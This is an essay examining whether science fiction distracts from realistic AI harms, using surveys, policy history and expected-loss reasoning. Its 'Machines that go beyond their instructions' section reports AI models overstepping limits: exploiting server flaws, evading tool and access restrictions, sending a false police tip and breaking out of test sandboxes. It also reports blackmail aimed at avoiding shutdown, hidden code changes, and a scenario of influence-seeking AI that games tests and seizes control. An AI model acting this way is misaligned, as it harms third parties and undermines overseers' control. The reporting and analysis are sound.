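Investment in generative AI grew to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it both attracted investors and made people more worried about where AI was heading. They add that some of the money could pay for work on current problems. ChatGPT probably explains most of the growth, although investors it had already impressed might have been more impressed to hear that its successors could overpower humanity.

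Technology executives were prominent signatories of the extinction statement of May 2023, but academics, politicians and philanthropists signed it too. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. Technology executives therefore probably owe their influence to their wealth and position rather than to talk of extinction. However, the list of signatories is weak evidence of whom ministers listen to in private.

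There is less evidence for or against the claim that companies steer the debate. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024, and that whistleblowers alleged OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks. A company that wanted to frighten people about the future would have less reason to silence its staff. But these are only two incidents, and a company can apologise for one product while hoping that politicians will discuss something more distant. Swoboda and colleagues accept that companies could distract people by talking abstractly about future systems and playing down current harms, but consider this risky because frightened voters may demand regulation straight away.

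In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one that aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. One of his reasons for the veto resembles the distraction argument: he said the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Swoboda and colleagues also cite, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California legislated on both catastrophic and more immediate risks that year. In September, Governor Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks that was narrower than Biden's order, and two weeks later he signed one on companion chatbots.

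Swoboda and colleagues still concede that there may be "some" distraction, because the two kinds of danger can call for different remedies. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might be a priority for someone concerned about discrimination but might do nothing to prevent extinction. An agency with one budget for AI safety would have to decide how much to spend on removing such material.

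### Documented harms and international summits

International meetings provide better evidence for the critics than Californian law does. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers on the risks and harms of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and sorted its findings into 14 categories. Researchers had written at length about discrimination, false information, violations of privacy and the exploitation of workers and natural resources.

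Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that this research had too little influence on Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit and on the Hiroshima process, the G7's discussions on how to govern AI. They say both gave priority to technical safety and speculative catastrophes, and they call the result a "visibility gap" between real consequences and speculative risks. They also note that the communities AI harms most have little say in how it is developed or governed.

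The review shows that governments had plenty of research to use, but it didn't measure how much attention they paid to each danger. The British summit's programme gives some indication. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had announced this emphasis in advance, explaining that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with misinformation, bias and automation.

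Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to climate summits, which prioritize global warming over habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison works fairly well for a biased hiring program that one country can ban, but less well for false information, which crosses borders as easily as a rogue AI would.

It is also unclear what the summit displaced. If Britain would have held an AI summit anyway, fear of extinction may have taken up two or three roundtables that could have dealt with current harms. But if the government called the summit because of that fear, there would otherwise have been no summit, and the roundtable on rights and fairness was a gain for the critics' cause.

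### After the warnings of 2023

Swoboda and colleagues take some of their evidence from a late-2023 review that looked for signs of distraction after the open letter and the extinction statement. The review's author worked in AI governance and felt closer to the camp concerned about extinction. The evidence in the review came from new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism.

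The search data start in January 2022. Simply comparing searches before and after the warnings could mislead, because ChatGPT raised interest in everything to do with AI. The author therefore used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of interest in AI generally. The table gives results for five topics in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for each topic normally vary. The second column shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk on searches for the topic, with a 95% range of uncertainty. The third shows how much searches for the topic changed after the warnings.

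| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |

The estimate for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, is the table's clearest sign of one danger drawing attention to another. Copyright shows the clearest sign of displacement, but people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate for AI ethics is also negative, though small. The model assumes that the other influences on these searches are independent of one another, which the author admitted was unrealistic. For instance, news of a lawsuit against an AI company could lead people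 to search for both copyright and AI ethics.

Prominent critics of extinction talk, including Arvind Narayanan and the linguist Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings. The dispute may have helped them, since journalists who report that some scientists fear extinction usually want to quote somebody who disagrees.

Grants to organisations that work on AI's current harms also did not fall. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation's support for Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's current harms.

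Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings. The figures also come from funders that were already interested in current harms. Much of the money for research on extinction came from other donors, such as Open Philanthropy, so a grant for one cause did not necessarily take money from the other. Competition between the two is more likely within a single government budget or university.

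Between June and November 2023, members of the US Congress introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Introducing a bill takes much less of a legislature's time than passing one, so these bills are better evidence of what politicians noticed than of what Congress was prepared to act on.

The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet campaigners seldom complain that climate change distracts from it. Rich countries reduced their air pollution, but they might have reduced it faster if climate change had received less attention. The author judged each of the five kinds of evidence weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction hypothesis. The evidence covered only about half a year, which is too short to detect a slow shift in what institutions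 fund.

### What AI news is about

Existential risk makes up a fairly small part of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect of AI the articles mentioned, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

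Societal risks accounted for 50.6% of the coverage and existential risks for 7.24%. Cognitive risks (14.2%), risks from harmful content (8.29%), legal risks and risks to people's rights also received more coverage than existential risks. Only environmental risks (1.86%) received less.

These figures suggest that extinction doesn't dominate the news, but warnings about it could still have displaced coverage of other risks. An average over almost three years could conceal a few weeks in 2023 when extinction did dominate, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say that English-language media amplified warnings of catastrophe throughout that year. The percentages also don't distinguish a front-page story from a paragraph near the end of a business report. Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so their sample may underrepresent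 newspapers that charge readers.

American news also has gaps that would concern both camps. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that misinformation accounted for about 21% of coverage in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Three categories received little coverage: privacy and security, people's interactions with AI, and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The same category names appear in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose safety category includes AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. If the study used the names in the same way, journalists were neglecting both surveillance and loss of control. Talk of extinction is unlikely to have caused the neglect of loss of control.

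To test for displacement, researchers would need weekly counts for each danger, as Zhu had for the deficit and the Gulf War. Even a clear fall in articles about bias after a rise in articles about extinction would not show whether science fiction contributed to it.

### From films to policy

Several writers have claimed that films influence AI policy. An early example is *Policymakers, Don't Take Your Clues from "Techno-pocalypse" Movies* (2016), a post by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology. ITIF complains that wild depictions of technology sometimes affect policy decisions, but its example is prominent scientists' warnings that humans might lose control of AI, which are not policy decisions. ITIF also points out that fear of evil machines has been part of popular culture for more than 200 years, but this doesn't show that these scientists got their concerns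 from it.

An American law journal article makes the argument in more detail. It discusses proposals for AI companies to pause development, for legislators to impose a moratorium, and for a new federal agency to license advanced AI. It draws on social science to argue that decades of films and television series about murderous machines encourage audiences to view AI negatively. It adds that a moratorium could be hard to lift because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and that licensing could stifle innovation. The article concludes that policymakers should take account of science fiction's distorting influence before they decide.

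The first step of this argument has mixed support, since the survey by Brewer and colleagues found that science fiction viewers were no more likely than others to describe AI as dangerous. A larger problem is that the argument also needs evidence that films influenced the people who drafted the proposals, or that politicians supported the proposals because voters had seen the films. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause, has complained for years about journalists who illustrate its work with the Terminator. A moratorium would have the same drawbacks whether its supporters got the idea from a film or from a technical paper.

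The law article's complaint, that films will lead to too much regulation of AI, also differs from the charge that science fiction distracts people from more realistic risks. Such regulation might suit critics who want more attention on immediate harms, since a federal licensing agency could test models for bias as well as for dangerous behaviour.

Films could influence policymakers without pressure from voters. Drezner argues that experts as well as ordinary citizens turn to fiction when they try to understand a new danger, because there are few historical examples of technology that threatened to end the world. The Indian think tank ORF says those in policy circles increasingly realise that new technology is arriving too fast for people to separate scientific speculation from science fiction.

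Politicians do mention fiction in official documents. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics begins with Frankenstein's monster and Čapek's robots. It then deals at length with more ordinary and immediate concerns, such as who should pay when a robot causes damage, how to insure self-driving cars, and what automation will do to jobs. A reference to fiction is therefore poor evidence that fiction has narrowed anyone's attention.

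Charli Carpenter, whose surveys found that the label "killer robots" had little effect, has also studied the people who campaign against these weapons. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter notes that many scholars of international relations say popular culture and global policy are connected, but few have looked for the connection in observational data. Carpenter looked for it by interviewing leading campaigners and attending key events in the effort to ban fully autonomous weapons.

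The study builds on constitutive theories of fiction's influence, which hold that stories help form the ideas through which people understand an issue, such as what a "killer robot" is, and needn't cause any particular decision. Interviews and observation suit this kind of question because they can show how and when campaigners talk about films. They can't answer Paul Scharre's question about how the debate would have gone without the *Terminator* films. For that, researchers would need records of a decision somebody made because of a film, which is why the case of *WarGames* and American computer security policy attracts so much interest.

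Campaigners also used films deliberately. When a new version of *RoboCop* reached cinemas in February 2014, Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published an article on the campaign's website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Three months later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on diplomats' talks under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations". The campaigners had chosen their cause before then, and Human Rights Watch had published its case against the weapons in 2012. The films gave them a way to interest journalists in a weapon few people had heard of.

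## Which AI risks are realistic, and what a likeness to science fiction shows

Films that drew everyone's attention to killer robots would do little harm if killer robots were the main danger. The argument against science fiction therefore depends on its fourth step, that the dangers stories leave out are more likely or more important than the ones they show. Critics usually make this point by calling the neglected dangers "realistic", which can mean at least four things.

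### Four meanings of "realistic"

People sometimes call a danger realistic because someone has documented it, as researchers have with software that discriminates against job applicants. They may instead mean that it is probable, which it can be before it has ever happened. Or they may mean only that it is physically possible. Sending an assassin back in time probably isn't, but nothing in physics seems to prevent a computer from outwitting people. They may also mean that the danger is worth acting on, which depends on how likely it is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone can reduce it.

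A danger can pass one of these tests and fail another. A propaganda campaign that nobody reads may be well documented but hardly worth a new law. An accidental nuclear war has never happened, but governments still try to prevent one. *Nature*'s editors contrasted extinction with "actual risks", by which they seem to have meant documented ones. Richards and colleagues made a claim about probability when they called death by superintelligence extremely unlikely. Neither claim is enough to show that a danger isn't worth acting on.

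"Risk" is ambiguous too. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) lists four uses of the word: an unwanted event, the cause of the event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Someone may call the risk of extinction small because they mean its probability, while an opponent calls it enormous because they multiply that probability by eight billion lives.

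Experts who argue about existential risk seldom disagree about what AI has already done. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract guests' arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships.

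On existential risk, the contradictions came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree that extinction is unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. But if other experts disagree for the same reasons, documenting more harms won't settle which dangers are realistic.

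### When a less likely danger deserves more attention

The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has a 95% chance of losing $20 billion to AI-assisted fraud over ten years, and a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that would cost it $5 trillion.

| Danger | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
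| Fraud | 95% | $20 billion | $19 billion |
| Catastrophe | 1% | $5 trillion | $50 billion |
| Catastrophe, on a lower guess | 0.1% | $5 trillion | $5 billion |

At a probability of 1%, the catastrophe is far less likely than the fraud, but its expected loss is more than two and a half times as large. So a critic can't show that fraud deserves more attention just by showing that it is more likely.

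The last row illustrates the usual objection that such calculations rest on guesses. The ranking reverses if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.38%, and nobody can measure whether the probability for AI is above or below that figure. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher explained that "10% doominess" meant failing to align AI might make the future 10% worse in expectation, then added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." Kasirzadeh also warns that unprecedented dangers are hard to quantify and that data on them are scarce.

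The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency room staff follow this principle when they check many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one does much more harm than a false alarm.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned, without a large set of trials to draw on, that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA officials pressed for the launch anyway. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, which is close to the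 engineers' rough estimate.

For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a crude upper limit on risk based on commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even that level of risk would mean 800 expected deaths among eight billion people. The disputed probabilities for AI are much higher. A scientist who is 95% sure that AI can't cause extinction leaves a 5% chance that it can, which is half a million times Price's limit.

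The principle has an obvious problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a sufficiently terrible outcome matters even at a tiny probability, anyone could block anything by describing such an outcome. Price accepts this worry as fair in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. This is a good reply to *Nature*, which offered no estimate. It is weaker against experts who think the probability is tiny, since they reject the estimates it relies on. Price grants that there are major figures on both sides, and argues that those who want to drop the subject need to be much surer than those who want to keep it open.

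However, a danger can be worth taking seriously without deserving most of the money. Suppose that, in the invented country, $1 billion would prevent a tenth of the fraud but would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%. Spending it on fraud would save an expected $1.9 billion, compared with $0.5 billion for the catastrophe. Preventing fraud would therefore be the better use of the money, even though the catastrophe has the larger expected loss. The answer would change if somebody found a cheap enough way to prevent the catastrophe.

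### Five dangers compared

Five AI dangers, sorted by whether each is documented and whether it appears in films, don't divide into two groups as neatly as critics of AI fiction often suggest.

| Danger | Documented? | Like the films? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted influence campaigns | Yes | No |
| Job losses among the young | Disputed | No |
| AI agents acting outside instructions on real websites | Yes | Partly |
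| Machine takeover | No | Yes |
| Slow loss of human control | No | Very little |

Influence campaigns are the easiest risk to classify. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russia-linked operation built around a website of copied and misattributed academic work. The site included an index of countries' "sovereignty" that portrayed Russia favourably. According to Fortune (2026), an earlier operation used ChatGPT to write German-language political material before Germany's federal election, some of it supporting the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland.

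Documenting such campaigns doesn't show that they work. OpenAI thought the Russian website had reached fairly small audiences. But some of these operations directly concern what the public thinks about AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports on two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used its models to try to interfere in Americans' arguments about AI.

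It is harder to know whether young people are losing jobs to AI. Companies may hire fewer beginners because software can do their work or because business is bad, and the people who don't get hired can seldom tell which. Researchers still disagree about how much AI contributes. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) gave at least a 10% chance that American unemployment would exceed 10% within five years unless governments or others intervened. That is a forecast, so critics who want to focus on present harms rather than speculation can't count the whole jobs problem as a present harm.

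Some harms may also be common but poorly documented. Carlini thinks unreliable AI systems could plausibly do a billion dollars in damage across a few hundred million people. With 300 million victims, each would lose about $3.30, which is too little for most people to report or for a newspaper to investigate.

### Machines that go beyond their instructions

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described things its Claude models had done on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world effects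 minimal.

The case that attracted the most attention involved an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about the murder, it found a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police site marked the message as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nearly three months later.

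Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. So it is debatable whether this model disobeyed its instructions or did something foolish that nobody had thought to forbid. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

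More serious incidents had come earlier. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet from inside a test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that the models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

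Such behaviour was far more common in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, about a fifth, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models were off. These conditions probably explain much of the difference from Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs, so we can't infer from either figure how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

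Fifty years ago, a machine that left its enclosure and attacked other people's computers existed only in stories. AI models have now done this, but without other parts of the plot. In a September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done or coordinate with other agents. They were doing an assigned task too zealously, rather than fighting for their own survival as Skynet does. However, when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

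AI models have also shown self-preservation, though in simulations. The Jerusalem Post describes 2025 tests in which Claude Opus 4 worked in a fictional company and faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. It resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios. In one, it used blackmail after reading emails suggesting that it would be shut down, which recalls HAL in *2001*. Anthropic later documented models that altered records or hid a code change.

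Researchers design these scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so a 96% blackmail rate doesn't mean that office software usually blackmails people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raises this problem in its report on another simulation, in which Claude kept warning about a failed safety test after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau also questions how much companies' findings can prove, given their incentives. Claude's behaviour in that simulation doesn't fit easily into a film about rebellious machines, since many viewers would side with a model that disobeys its boss to report a danger.

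Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes the blackmail originally came from internet text in the training data that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Anthropic says it has eliminated the behaviour in newer models. If the explanation is right, Claude resembled HAL partly because it had learned from stories like HAL's, so the resemblance isn't independent evidence that screenwriters understood how machines would behave. A model that picks up a motive from fiction could still do as much damage as one that acquired it another way.

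### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Machine takeover and slow loss of control are both undocumented, and both would be existential risks, but only takeover resembles a science fiction film. Kasirzadeh distinguishes them with two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a very capable AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

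Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated system affect one another, to describe how the accumulation could happen. A disturbance spreads from one part of the system to others, grows as errors cause more errors, and eventually pushes the system past a threshold. Electrical grids can fail this way when one power station shuts down and overloads the rest. In Kasirzadeh's account, economies, governments and armies are linked like power stations, and AI can disturb all three.

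A scenario set in 2040 illustrates the idea. In it, faked evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with. For instance, voters who can't agree on what is true are unlikely to agree on how to help the unemployed. Kasirzadeh calls this a "perfect storm", an expression that a 2000 disaster film made popular.

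Every part of the scenario would have to happen, and it has many parts, so that exact future is very unlikely. The hypothesis is broader, because disruptions could build up in many other combinations, and people tend to underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that can come about in many ways. But Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it, and societies often recover from shocks. A defender of the hypothesis would need to show that AI's harms accumulate faster than people can repair them.

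Christiano's *What failure looks like*, from 2019, describes a gradual failure that begins with how goals are measured. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, and worse at goals they can't, such as helping the voter work out which candidate would make society better. Christiano expects this gap to widen. A police force might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, and the AI could do this by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints. At first, people would notice the suppression and choose a better measure. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to choose the measures too, and human reasoning would gradually lose influence over what happened.

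This part of the account need not look like a disaster, so a public expecting the machines to attack one day would have nothing to react to. People might get richer for a while, and educated observers could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano writes that, in the short term, the forces taking control from humans would resemble corporate lobbying.

The second part of the account is more like a film. Training a system means searching through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. A system that sought influence would have a reason to score well, because systems that perform well are given more responsibility. It would behave properly for as long as doing so helped it gain influence, and tests for good behaviour might only teach it to pass tests. Then some automated systems would fail together, perhaps during a war or a major cyberattack.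 Systems seeking influence would no longer gain anything by cooperating, and humans could quickly and permanently lose control.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, and says any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. If AI improved very fast, Christiano would expect something closer to the caricature in which one system suddenly overpowers everyone.

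Christiano expected small, visible failures before a catastrophe, and warned that if people became good at stopping them, they might never see a medium-sized failure that frightened them into acting. The 2026 incident in which an agent filled in a police form was a small failure. Experts disagree on forecasts such as whether it is part of a series that will end in catastrophe.

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, critics who want attention on immediate harms and those who fear superintelligence disagree less sharply, because surveillance and false information would be both harms in their own right and early stages of a possible collapse. A film about sudden war with machines would then distract from an existential risk as well as from everyday injustice. If the decisive hypothesis is right, reducing those harms might do little to prevent extinction, and a film about a sudden takeover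 would at least depict the right kind of event.

### Arguing from resemblance

Many things that appeared in science fiction later happened, so the objection that a danger sounds like science fiction, which people often make, is a poor argument if taken literally. *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives examples from the 1950s. In a 1958 story, a man wins an art competition with a machine's drawing, and in 2022 an image made with the AI program Midjourney won a ribbon at the Colorado State Fair.

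Other examples concern harms that critics of extinction talk take seriously. In the 1953 comic "Judgment Day", an astronaut visits a planet where robots discriminate against one another based on the colour of their casings. In the 1958 story "All the Troubles of the World", officials put a man under house arrest because a computer predicts a crime, and the arrest makes the crime more likely. An origin in fiction is not a reason to ignore a danger, since it would also have been a reason to ignore biased algorithms and predictive policing.

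The examples leave out all the stories that never came true, so they don't show that fiction predicts well. A likeness to fiction counts against a danger only to the extent that dangers that never happen are more likely to appear in fiction than dangers that do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the dangers that never happen appear in stories, and 60% of those that do happen. Learning that a danger comes from science fiction would then multiply the odds of its happening by 60/80, or three-quarters. A 10% chance would fall to about 7.7%, which justifies slightly more doubt but is far from enough to settle whether the danger is real.

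A commenter on the post replied that critics use "science fiction" as shorthand for a longer argument. They mean that there is no clear sign of the danger now and no obvious way to reach it with well-understood technology. In their view, the danger would become real only if other inventions from fiction did too, such as tiny machines that rebuild matter or hidden switches in the human mind, and a person who finds it plausible anyway has probably met it in stories. The commenter didn't claim that this argument was right, but pointed out that a list of successful predictions does little to rebut it, since faster-than-light travel and teleportation are also common in fiction and remain far off.

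This is a much better argument, but its weak point is the claim that there is no known path to a takeover. Christiano tries to describe one that requires no exotic inventions. It depends on companies and governments handing more decisions to AI, which they are doing, and on training producing systems that seek influence, which remains uncertain. The incidents of 2026 showed that AI models can get out of a test and into other companies' computers on their own. They didn't show that a model could survive for long outside human control or defeat people who were trying to stop it. Anyone who says today that no path is known therefore has to say which step is missing, and some steps have larger gaps than others.

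A resemblance to science fiction also doesn't make the rest of the story more probable. If a model behaves like HAL in one test, the result bears only on the part of *2001* that it matches.

### Dismissal by association

The criticism so far has been that fiction draws too much attention to the danger it shows. But fiction could also lead people to dismiss a real danger because it reminds them of a film. Matthew Green's remark about people "who saw Terminator too many times" is an example.

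According to Carlini, the argument that AI will kill everyone sounds like dystopian science fiction, so "many entirely reasonable researchers" also dismiss dangers that sound nothing like it. Carlini's examples are students who stop learning because they rely on chatbots, machine learning in parole and health decisions, and cheap fraud aimed at individual victims. If Carlini is right, ridicule of Skynet does lead researchers to dismiss immediate harms, which hurts both camps of critics.

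Carlini's remedy is to present the dangers as points on one spectrum, starting with the ones people already find believable. Carlini argues that extinction, the last point, is strictly less likely than the rest, because any world in which AI kills everyone would first go through other bad events. Carlini acknowledges that this holds only if AI improves slowly enough for those events to come first. Even if extinction is the least likely danger, it could still have the largest expected loss.

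Eden (2016) made an earlier complaint in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers on the idea that AI might cause an abrupt break in human history. Eden found that critics often attacked the plots of films as if they were the scientific hypotheses. Some even attributed those plots to researchers who had taken care to reject them. Eden insists that the researchers feared an indifferent AI, not a malevolent one like Skynet in *The Terminator*. But Skynet's motive in the dialogue is self-preservation, so Eden seems to have misremembered the film.

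Many people who explain AI risk to the public try to avoid ridicule by rejecting the comparison with *The Terminator*. Kelsey Piper, for example, thinks the film makes the whole subject look ridiculous. In a 2018 interview that skluug quotes, the writer Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious machines "a cartoon fear", and Eliezer Yudkowsky said that all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. Dylan Matthews's article for the news site Vox was headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier."

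skluug replies in a post titled "AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not". The case for worrying about AI has two steps, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals, and both are in the film. skluug suspects that communicators deny the likeness because audiences think the film is silly and they don't want to seem silly too. That would be dishonest, and it might also fail. Audiences find the film silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it, and a speaker who denies the likeness and then describes a machine exterminating humanity will confuse them.

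The Vox article shows how avoiding comparisons with *The Terminator* can misrepresent the danger. Matthews explained Christiano's influence-seeking systems as machines that are good at persuading people. Christiano replied that he meant "influence" to include control of the military, which is much closer to Skynet. However, skluug's two steps fit Christiano's gradual failure less well, and they leave out everything Kasirzadeh adds. A listener who accepts that AI risk is like the film still needs to hear which parts are alike, and interviewers rarely allow time to explain that.

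The two sides also disagree about how the comparison affects an audience, and neither has tested the effect. Researchers could describe one of the 2026 incidents to two groups, mention *The Terminator* to only one, and then ask both groups how seriously they take the dangers of takeover and fraud. If Piper is right, the group that heard about the film should take the danger of takeover less seriously. If Carlini's observation about researchers also applies to the public, that group should take fraud less seriously as well.

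The evidence that people dismiss AI risks because they resemble science fiction consists mostly of remarks and recollections. Carlini doesn't say how many researchers reacted this way, and some of them may have had better reasons than the resemblance to a film. Price reports that critics quoted by *The Washington Post* in 2023 said claims about extinction sounded "closer to a religion than research", so people can dismiss the subject without comparing it to science fiction.

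Surveys give little sign of widespread dismissal. About three-quarters of Americans tell pollsters that they worry about human survival, so *The Terminator* can't have made the idea laughable to most of them. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, people who found AI in films unrealistic were more likely to select job losses and surveillance. This is the reverse of what Carlini saw among researchers, though the survey can't show why. Dismissal may be more common among experts, who risk their reputations by sounding like a film, than among people who can admit they are worried without losing anything.

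## Earlier stories accused of fixing attention on the wrong danger

Critics have also accused stories about government surveillance and climate change of fixing attention on the wrong danger, and those cases are better documented than that of AI fiction. Three research teams questioned people about climate change around the release of one disaster film, and historians can compare the warnings in famous stories with the laws governments later passed.

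### Watching for Big Brother

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is as specific as *The Terminator*, and even names the year. A single party rules, its leader Big Brother stares from posters, and telescreens watch people in their homes while the Thought Police look for disloyalty. A reader who took the novel as a guide would watch for a government that spies on its citizens, lies to them and tortures those who object. Private companies play almost no part in the story.

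In the foreword to *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), the media critic Neil Postman argued that Americans had watched for the wrong danger. They looked out for the tyranny Orwell described, and when 1984 arrived without it, they congratulated themselves on the strength of their democracy. He thought they had forgotten Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), in which, as he puts it, "no Big Brother is required" to take away people's autonomy, maturity and history. Huxley's citizens have drugs and amusements and don't want anything else. Postman thought television was having a similar effect in America by turning politics, news and education into entertainment.

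This is very close to the charge against AI fiction, but Postman was interpreting a national mood rather than measuring it. Nobody asked Americans in 1984 whether they would have worried more about television if they had never heard of Big Brother. Many already worried about it, and in 1961 the head of the agency that regulates American broadcasting called television a "vast wasteland".

Orwell also included some of the danger Huxley warned about. The Party in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* keeps most of the population quiet with football, beer, gambling and songs composed by a machine. Few people mean any of this when they call something Orwellian, so if the novel did narrow anyone's attention, that is partly because of what readers remember from it. Postman's remedy was to remind them of Huxley's *Brave New World*.

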